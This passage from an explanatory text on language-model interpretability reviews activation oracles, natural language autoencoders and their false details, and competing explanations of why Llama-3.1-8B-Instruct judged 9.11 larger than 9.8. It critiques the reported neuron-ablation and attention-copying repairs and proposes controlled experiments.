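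The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model. An exact match requires the whole prediction to be right. The F1 score covers only whether the answer changed, and balances missed changes against false alarms.

| Model making the prediction | Patching, exact match | Patching, F1 | Removing a hint, exact match | Removing a hint, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 80.2 | 83.4% | 87.0 |
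| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 73.9 | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 24.4 | 8.9% | 44.4 |

Without training, Qwen did very poorly at this. It predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom acknowledge hints. Training raised the scores a lot, but the trained copy still got more than a third of the patching results at least partly wrong.

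Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to privileged access to its own internals. The result of the hint experiment may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can process the question much as the original does, so it may be able to work out the original's answer without any insight into how the original reached it.

In a third experiment, models learned to describe what the activations of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B, represent. The similar Llama-3-8B did about as well as a copy of the target, and Li and colleagues found that performance increased with the similarity between the describing model's activations and the target's. The advantage apparently comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

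The researchers scored these descriptions by using them to predict where in a text an activation pattern would occur. The predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual pattern for ordinary activations, but only 0.32 for the difference between the activations on two similar prompts. That difference is what we most need to understand in a contrast pair. Training did help with it, since the best method without training scored 0.21.

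### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. We could give it the activation at the last token of request A and ask whether the request involves children. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training, which combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks and prediction of the text before or after the activations. The paper identifies problems with the conversations and the text-prediction task. Its proposed changes include feeding activations from several layers and tokens to the oracle.

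Researchers validate oracles on models with a planted secret, so they know the right answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that their oracles matched or exceeded the best existing methods on such tests. In one test, the models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model* reports that the oracle identified only 21% of the words, though the best alternative identified just 4%.

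Those oracles came from ordinary models without the secrets. In August 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues tested oracles made from models that already had the behaviour in question. They trained one oracle from a small model fixated on Italian food, one from a small model fixated on military submarines, and a third from a model with neither fixation. The approximate detection scores below are for oracles that received the difference between the activations of the model under test and those of another model.

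| Fixation of the models under test | Oracle from a model with neither | Oracle from an Italian-food model | Oracle from a submarine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Submarines | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Each oracle worked well on the other fixation but largely failed to detect its own, so the cause can't be poor training in general. The researchers suggest thinking of each activation as an average plus a deviation that depends on the text. The correct answers in training concern only the deviation, so the oracle learns to ignore the average. If every training activation contains a fixation on Italian food, the fixation becomes part of the average and the oracle stops reporting it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not tested it directly.

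The result suggests that, for a contrast pair, an oracle may describe the difference between A and B but omit the model's general tendency that makes the difference matter. For example, it might report that A mentions pasta without reporting that the model is fixated on Italian food. We therefore shouldn't conclude that a property is absent just because an oracle doesn't mention it.

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in English without needing prepared questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts, a verbalizer that turns an activation h into an English description and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of the variation among activations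 that the reconstructions capture. If this is 0.8, the total squared error is a fifth of what it would be if every reconstruction were the average activation.

But a description can lead to a good reconstruction without being a good explanation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Much of the score may therefore come from quoting the input. The researchers don't consider this a major problem so far, because the descriptions matched or beat the standard version's on most of their other tests.

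False details are a more serious problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which a model scored how well different descriptions matched an activation. The real description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent copies of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details.

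This weakness matters for contrast pairs because the descriptions of A's and B's activations may differ in just one claim. If only A's description mentions children, the verbalizer may have invented that detail, or left it out of B's description by chance. We should therefore generate several descriptions of each activation and look for claims that recur. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a more direct approach, in which the verbalizer describes the difference between two activations.

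The reconstructor also lets us test a claim by experiment. We could delete the mention of children from A's description, turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and add the change from the first to the second to A's activation during a run. If the margin falls towards B's, and deleting an unrelated claim has little effect, the model probably uses the information about children. If the margin doesn't move, the claim may be false, or the reconstructor may not have translated the edit accurately. In that case, replacing "nursery" in the request itself is the safer test.

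## Choosing between rival explanations: why 9.11 was judged larger than 9.8

In 2024, people noticed that several chatbots judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, and explanations spread quickly, most of them reasonable-sounding. Researchers have since reported two ways of correcting the error in one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by changing its activations. The explanation given for one repair involves Bible verses, and the explanation for the other involves even-numbered attention heads. Both repairs could work even if neither explanation is true, so we need other evidence to choose between the explanations.

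### How common the error is now

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked six open models whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. The versions trained to follow instructions had reported error rates from 5% for Gemma-2B to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B. We shouldn't rely on the exact figures, because ten runs per model can give only multiples of 10%, and five of the 12 rates in the table, such as 85% and 25%, are not.

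Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report in a footnote to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that language models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Their example uses whole numbers, 570 and 580, so the result may not hold for decimals of different lengths. When one number was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only 55%.

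Stronger models still make related mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Errors in carrying and in lining up the digits accounted for 63% to 92% of their mistakes. Misaligned digits may also contribute to the 9.11 error, but adding long numbers is a different task.

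Published tests of the newest models on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 are hard to find. Anyone can ask a current model the original question, but a right answer is weak evidence that it compares decimals correctly, because the model may have seen this famous question in training. Fresh pairs such as 6.7 and 6.13, in several prompt formats, make a better test.

### What each guess predicts

One popular guess is that the model treats the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. Another is that it treats them as dates, where September 11 comes after September 8. Neither guess has much direct evidence.

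Another guess is that the error comes from the tokenizer. Llama has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 into "9", "." and "8". According to Ni, the model compares the last tokens and answers that 9.11 is larger because 11 is more than 8. Ni describes no experiment that isolates the effect of this split.

The guess with the most experimental support is that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in question. They trained each probe to predict one digit of a number as a point on a circle, with digit t at (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so 9 is next to 0. Together, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of new numbers. Similar probes trained to predict the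 whole number as one point on a larger circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these digits. They moved one digit's representation to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model's output changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases, compared with the 0.1% they expected by chance, and came close in about half. The digits therefore have some influence on its output, though the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

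These experiments used only whole numbers, and the researchers left fractions to future work. Comparing 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because 8 is more than 1, so digits alone don't predict the error. It requires a further mistake, such as lining up the 8 with the last digit of 11, as we would when comparing the whole numbers 8 and 11.

All these guesses are meant to explain the same error, so we can't use that error to choose between them. We need pairs of numbers for which they predict different answers. The table includes two more guesses, that the model reads the numbers as Bible verses and that it prefers whichever number has more digits.

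| Pair | Dates | Bible verses | Software versions | More digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 40.8 and 40.11 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 200.8 and 200.11 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.03 | right | right | right | wrong |

If a model wrongly judges 40.11 larger than 40.8, it can't be reading them as dates, because no month has 40 days. It could be reading them as Bible verses, since Isaiah has verses 40:8 and 40:11. Verses can't explain the same error on numbers that start with 200, because no book of the Bible has 200 chapters, but software versions could, since a version can have any number. Version 9.03 comes before version 9.8, so of these explanations, only a preference for more digits would lead the model to judge 9.03 larger than 9.8.

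The hypothesis that tokenization caused the error makes the same predictions here as the hypothesis that the model read the numbers as software versions. To separate the two, we would have to split the same numbers into different tokens. One option is to test Mistral 7B, which uses a token for each digit, but it also differs from Llama in many other ways.

These predictions take each guess literally. A model might have learned from Bible verses to treat the digits after the point as a whole number, and then done the same with numbers that can't be verses. Bible verses in the training data would then be part of the cause of the error, even though the model wouldn't be representing them when it made the error.

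### Turning off the Bible-verse neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used an automatic procedure to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In October 2024 it released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active on a prompt and groups them by description. Sandoval recounts that when the model was asked to compare 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Each group suggests a possible explanation for the error, since people write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

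Transluce tested the Bible-verse explanation on 1,280 comparisons. The original model got 55% right, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. After Transluce set 500 Bible-verse neurons to zero, the model got 76% right. Zeroing random neurons instead gave between 54% and 57%. The typical sampling error for 1,280 independent questions is about 1.4 percentage points, so the improvement is much too large to be due to luck in the choice of questions. The error rate fell from 45% to 24%, a reduction of nearly half, although Sandoval describes it as a 21% reduction.

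Transluce warns that these neurons may simply have interfered with the comparison, that a neuron can have several roles, and that the result may partly reflect overfitting. In each case, the repair could work even if the Bible explanation were false.

If the neurons are a general distraction, turning them off should also help with tasks unrelated to verses, such as comparing 98 and 911. If they have several roles, the "Bible-verse neurons" may respond to any two whole numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including times and version numbers. Turning them off would then stop the model from treating the .11 as eleven, whether it learned to do so from Bible verses or from other text. We could check this with pairs such as 200.8 and 200.11, where the Bible-verse explanation predicts little improvement because no book of the Bible has 200 chapters.

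Researchers risk overfitting whenever they choose which neurons to turn off, and how many, by looking at the results. They can avoid this by fixing both choices and then testing them on new comparisons.

The repair might also have changed how often the model picks the longer number without improving its comparison of values. Suppose that in 700 out of 1,000 test pairs, the number with fewer digits is larger, as with 9.8 and 9.11. A model that ignores the values and picks the longer number 60% of the time gets 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46% right. If turning off some neurons makes it pick the longer number only 10% of the time, it gets 66% right, although it still ignores the values. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would reveal this, because the model would score 50% both before and after the repair.

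Random neurons may also be too weak a control. Most of them could be almost inactive on these questions, so setting them to zero would change little. A fairer control would turn off 500 neurons that are just as active on the same questions but have unrelated descriptions, such as music or chemistry. If turning those off also raised accuracy to 76%, we would have no reason to single out the Bible neurons.

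It is easy to find an appealing explanation for such a repair. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, a user reported asking Llama how many times the letter R occurs in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which the user linked to "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is weak evidence for the rupee explanation, because the user reported only one question with no control, and suppressing some other group of neurons might have worked too.

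### Copying attention from a format that works

Transluce asked why the model gets such questions wrong, while Sandoval asked why its answer to the same question changes with the prompt format. Sandoval's two formats make a contrast pair. The question-and-answer format begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:" on a new line, and the simple format gives the question followed by "Answer:". Sandoval reports that Llama was always wrong in the question-and-answer format and always right in the simple one.

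If this is correct, neither version numbers nor tokens alone can explain the difference, because both prompts contain the same two numbers. At most, they could cause it in combination with the format.

Sandoval then copied the attention in layer 10 from the simple run into the question-and-answer run, and the model answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error. The same intervention failed in layers 9 and 11. The results in both directions are good evidence that layer 10 attention matters for this pair of inputs, if the experiments are sound. Several details make their soundness hard to accept without a replication.

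The main claims rest on 1,000 runs each. All the runs used the same prompt at temperature zero, one prompt at a time and with a fixed random seed, so we would expect the same answer every time. Sandoval treats the runs as independent and calculates with 95% confidence that the repair works at least 99.7% of the time. This lower limit is 0.05^(1/n) for n successes in n independent tests. The 1,000 runs amount to only one test, which lowers the limit to 5%. We would also expect identical runs to give an error rate of either 0% or 100%, but the paper reports 95% for the model's official chat format in one place and 100% elsewhere.

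A better measure is how many different pairs of numbers the repair works on. Sandoval tested it on five pairs. The table also shows what three simple guesses predict, assuming the numbers appeared in the order shown.

| Pair | Part after the point read as a whole number | Attraction to September 11 | Always picks the second number | Reported answer | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | works |
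| 8.7 and 8.12 | wrong | right | wrong | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | wrong | right | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | wrong | right | wrong | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | fails |

The error appeared in two pairs, and the repair worked on one of them. The text nevertheless says that the repair succeeds whenever the error occurs, and also that it succeeds on 80% of pairs. An appendix lists four successes out of five. One success out of two is compatible with almost any true success rate.

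The usual guesses also fail to fit all these results. Reading the part after the point as a whole number predicts five errors, but only two occurred. The September 11 guess fits four of the five pairs. A new guess, that Llama overrates any number ending in .11, fits all five, but we made it after seeing the results. With so few pairs, we can nearly always find a rule that fits. We would have to test this one on new pairs, such as 8.9 and 8.11, before taking it seriously.

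An appendix labels a question-and-answer prompt "good" because it reliably gives the right answer. As printed, it differs from the failing prompt only because "A:" is on the same line as the question. Either the label is wrong or a line break is enough to reverse the answer, so anyone repeating the experiment should test both versions.

### The claim about even-numbered heads

Sandoval's most surprising claim is that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 repairs the error every time, while copying seven or fewer never does, and no combination of odd-numbered heads works. But one figure shows even-numbered heads succeeding individually, which conflicts with both this claim and a table that lists a success rate of zero for a single head.

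A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their numbering doesn't affect the result. There is no obvious reason why training would give even-numbered heads a special role.

The proposed mechanism can't produce the threshold either. According to Sandoval, a correct comparison needs five features, and each even-numbered head supplies two or three of them. If every set of eight heads supplies all five features, then each feature can be missing from at most seven of the 16 heads. A set of seven therefore fails only if it consists of exactly the heads that lack one of the features. That can be true of at most five of the 11,440 sets of seven, one for each feature, but Sandoval reports that seven heads always fail.

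The paper reports too little computing to have tested every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads 50 times each. That would take about 6.6 million runs, but the paper gives a total of more than 3,000 trials and an overall running time of four to five hours.

No one seems to have independently replicated these results. Sandoval links to the code, but the link to the saved activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". The dependence on format is plausible and easy to check, but we don't yet have good reason to believe the claim about even-numbered heads.

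### How the attention repair could work anyway

Sandoval sometimes describes copying the heads' outputs and sometimes copying their attention patterns, which are different experiments. The outputs contain information about the numbers in the simple prompt, so copying them might correct the answer just by bringing over part of it. To test this, we could copy from a simple-format prompt about 3.2 and 3.5, where the second number is larger. Llama should still answer "9.8" if copying restores its ability to compare numbers, but "9.11" if copying transfers a preference for the first or second number.

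Another problem with copying the patterns is that Sandoval matches the prompts by position. The question-and-answer prompt begins with "Q:", which the simple prompt lacks, so every later token is about two positions further along. A head that attended to the 9 in "9.8" in the simple run would therefore attend to something just before it in the other run. If the repair still works, it can't be because the heads now attend to the right numbers.

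Misaligned tokens may also explain why copying whole layers produced gibberish, which Sandoval attributes to the two formats using incompatible representations. Finally, if Llama's margin between the two answers is small, many disturbances in layer 10 would change its answer. Copying attention from prompts on unrelated subjects would show how often that happens.

### The right answer inside the model

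Yuchi and colleagues also suggest that a model may compute which number is larger and still answer incorrectly. They trained linear probes on the last token of questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe identified the larger number 94.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the model's own answers.

Part of this gap may come from how it was measured. The probe was trained on examples, while the model saw only one worked example before answering. The correct answer in that example was the first number, which was larger, but Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1's accuracy to 96.4%, so the model can learn to give the answer quite reliably.

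Yuchi and colleagues also examined whether better internal representations lead to better answers. They fine-tuned seven models again with an extra reward for making the probe accurate. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, but Llama-3.1's fell slightly, to 95.8%. To apply their idea to the 9.11 error, we would train a probe on decimals of different lengths and check whether it picks 9.8 in the format where Llama answers 9.11. To test whether the model uses this information, we would have to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

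### Letting the explanations compete

A study of a similar task shows how to compare rival explanations more fairly. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A model might convert both to the same unit, or it might combine two rough cues, that 110 is more than 1.2 and that a metre is longer than a centimetre.

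They turned each explanation into a formula for the model's preference between the two answers, fitted the formulas to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the true difference between the measurements explained 69% of the variation in the preference. The two rough cues explained 82% without any information about the size of the differences.

The results differed much more for measurements that were almost equal, where the cues often disagree. For these pairs, the true difference explained 2% and the rough cues explained 76%. Some of this gap is expected, because the true difference hardly varies among such pairs. But Sasaki and colleagues also changed the parts of the activations that corresponded to the cues, and the models' answers moved in the predicted directions.

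We can treat the guesses about 9.11 in the same way. For each pair, let every cue be +1 if it favours the first number and −1 if it favours the second. The logit margin of the first number over the second might then be roughly

m = 2 × (true value) + 1.5 × (part after the point as a whole number) + 1 × (more digits)

where the weights are invented. For 9.8 and 9.11, the margin is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model picks 9.11. For 9.8 and 9.03, it is 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the model picks 9.8. No single guess is the whole explanation, because removing either misleading cue would correct the first answer.

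The formula also shows how both repairs could be partly right. If the simple format reduces the weight from 1.5 to 0.75, the margin for 9.8 and 9.11 becomes +0.25 and the answer changes. Turning off the Bible-verse neurons might reduce the same weight. In both cases, the important fact would be that the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number, and the explanation wouldn't need to mention verses or even-numbered heads.

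### Checking the method on a random network

Sometimes the method of analysis, rather than the network, produces the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Likewise, if we test 200 groups of neurons that are unrelated to the network's answer and accept any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, we should expect about ten false discoveries.

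Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a randomisation check like the one for attribution scores, but for any method of analysis. If B is the number of copies with random weights, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only three or four, the smallest is 1/4 or 1/5, so they cannot give convincing evidence.

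In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from results on 100 randomised versions of BERT. A randomised network can leave a word like "dreadful" partly recognisable, so the review can still be easy to classify. When the probes predicted parts of speech, they did significantly better on BERT than on the randomised versions only at the middle layers.

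This control would be useful for the number probes too, since the digits are in the prompt and some information about them may survive random layers. In Yuchi and colleagues' study, the probes worked much better in later layers than in early ones, which suggests that the trained network computes the comparison. Random copies of the network would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from that computation.

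A random network can't answer the question about 9.8 and 9.11, so random networks aren't a suitable control for the repairs. But the same formula works if we replace random networks with random interventions. For Transluce's experiment, we would turn off 100 different sets of equally active neurons. If none of them raised accuracy to 76%, the p-value would be 1/101.

### When several explanations fit

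Good controls may still leave more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is set to 0. Someone who tested only A would report that A is the mechanism, and someone who tested only B would report that B is, although both experiments were correct. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple.

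Extra interventions resolve the disagreement. When we set X to 0 but force A to 1, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units.

Real networks can have far more possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logical functions, so that they could check every candidate explanation. One function was XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and give 1 if either is true.

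In one network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started with two possible procedures and swapped activations to find parts of the network that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. These criteria were therefore not enough to determine which procedure the network used or where.

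The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such small networks. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but that task was still simple.

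How much it matters that several explanations fit depends on what we want to use them for. If 500 explanations all predict that Llama will fail on 6.7 and 6.13 and that the same change to the prompt will fix it, we can use any of them to write a better prompt. But to claim that Llama computes the answer in one particular way, we would need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. Until we have one, we should report every explanation that still fits the evidence.

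### Planning a test for the 9.11 error

Before running anything, we should write down what each explanation predicts, what result would count against it and how large an effect we expect. This prevents us from adjusting the Bible explanation after seeing the answers. We can then write 200 new pairs with different whole-number parts. Each kind of pair from the table of guesses should appear equally often, and so should pairs in which the longer number is larger. We should ask about every pair in both orders and in all the formats.

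We use 100 pairs to choose the neurons, the layer and the strength of the intervention, and hold back the other 100 until those choices are final. If a repair corrects 80 out of 100 held-out errors, the true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. We should also count how many correct answers the repair makes wrong, and compare both counts with those from equally strong changes to unrelated neurons or attention heads.

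The final experiment would combine the two repairs. Suppose the average margin for the right answer is −2 in the question-and-answer format, turning off the Bible-verse neurons raises it to 0.5, and copying the attention raises it to 1. If the repairs act separately, using both should raise the margin by 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, to 3.5. If the margin reaches only 1.1, the effects overlap almost completely, and copying the attention may work mainly by changing the activity of those neurons. We could check this by copying the attention while holding the neurons at their original activations. If the answer becomes wrong again, the attention repair depends on the neurons. If the answer stays right, the attention affects the output by another route, which we should look for in the later layers.
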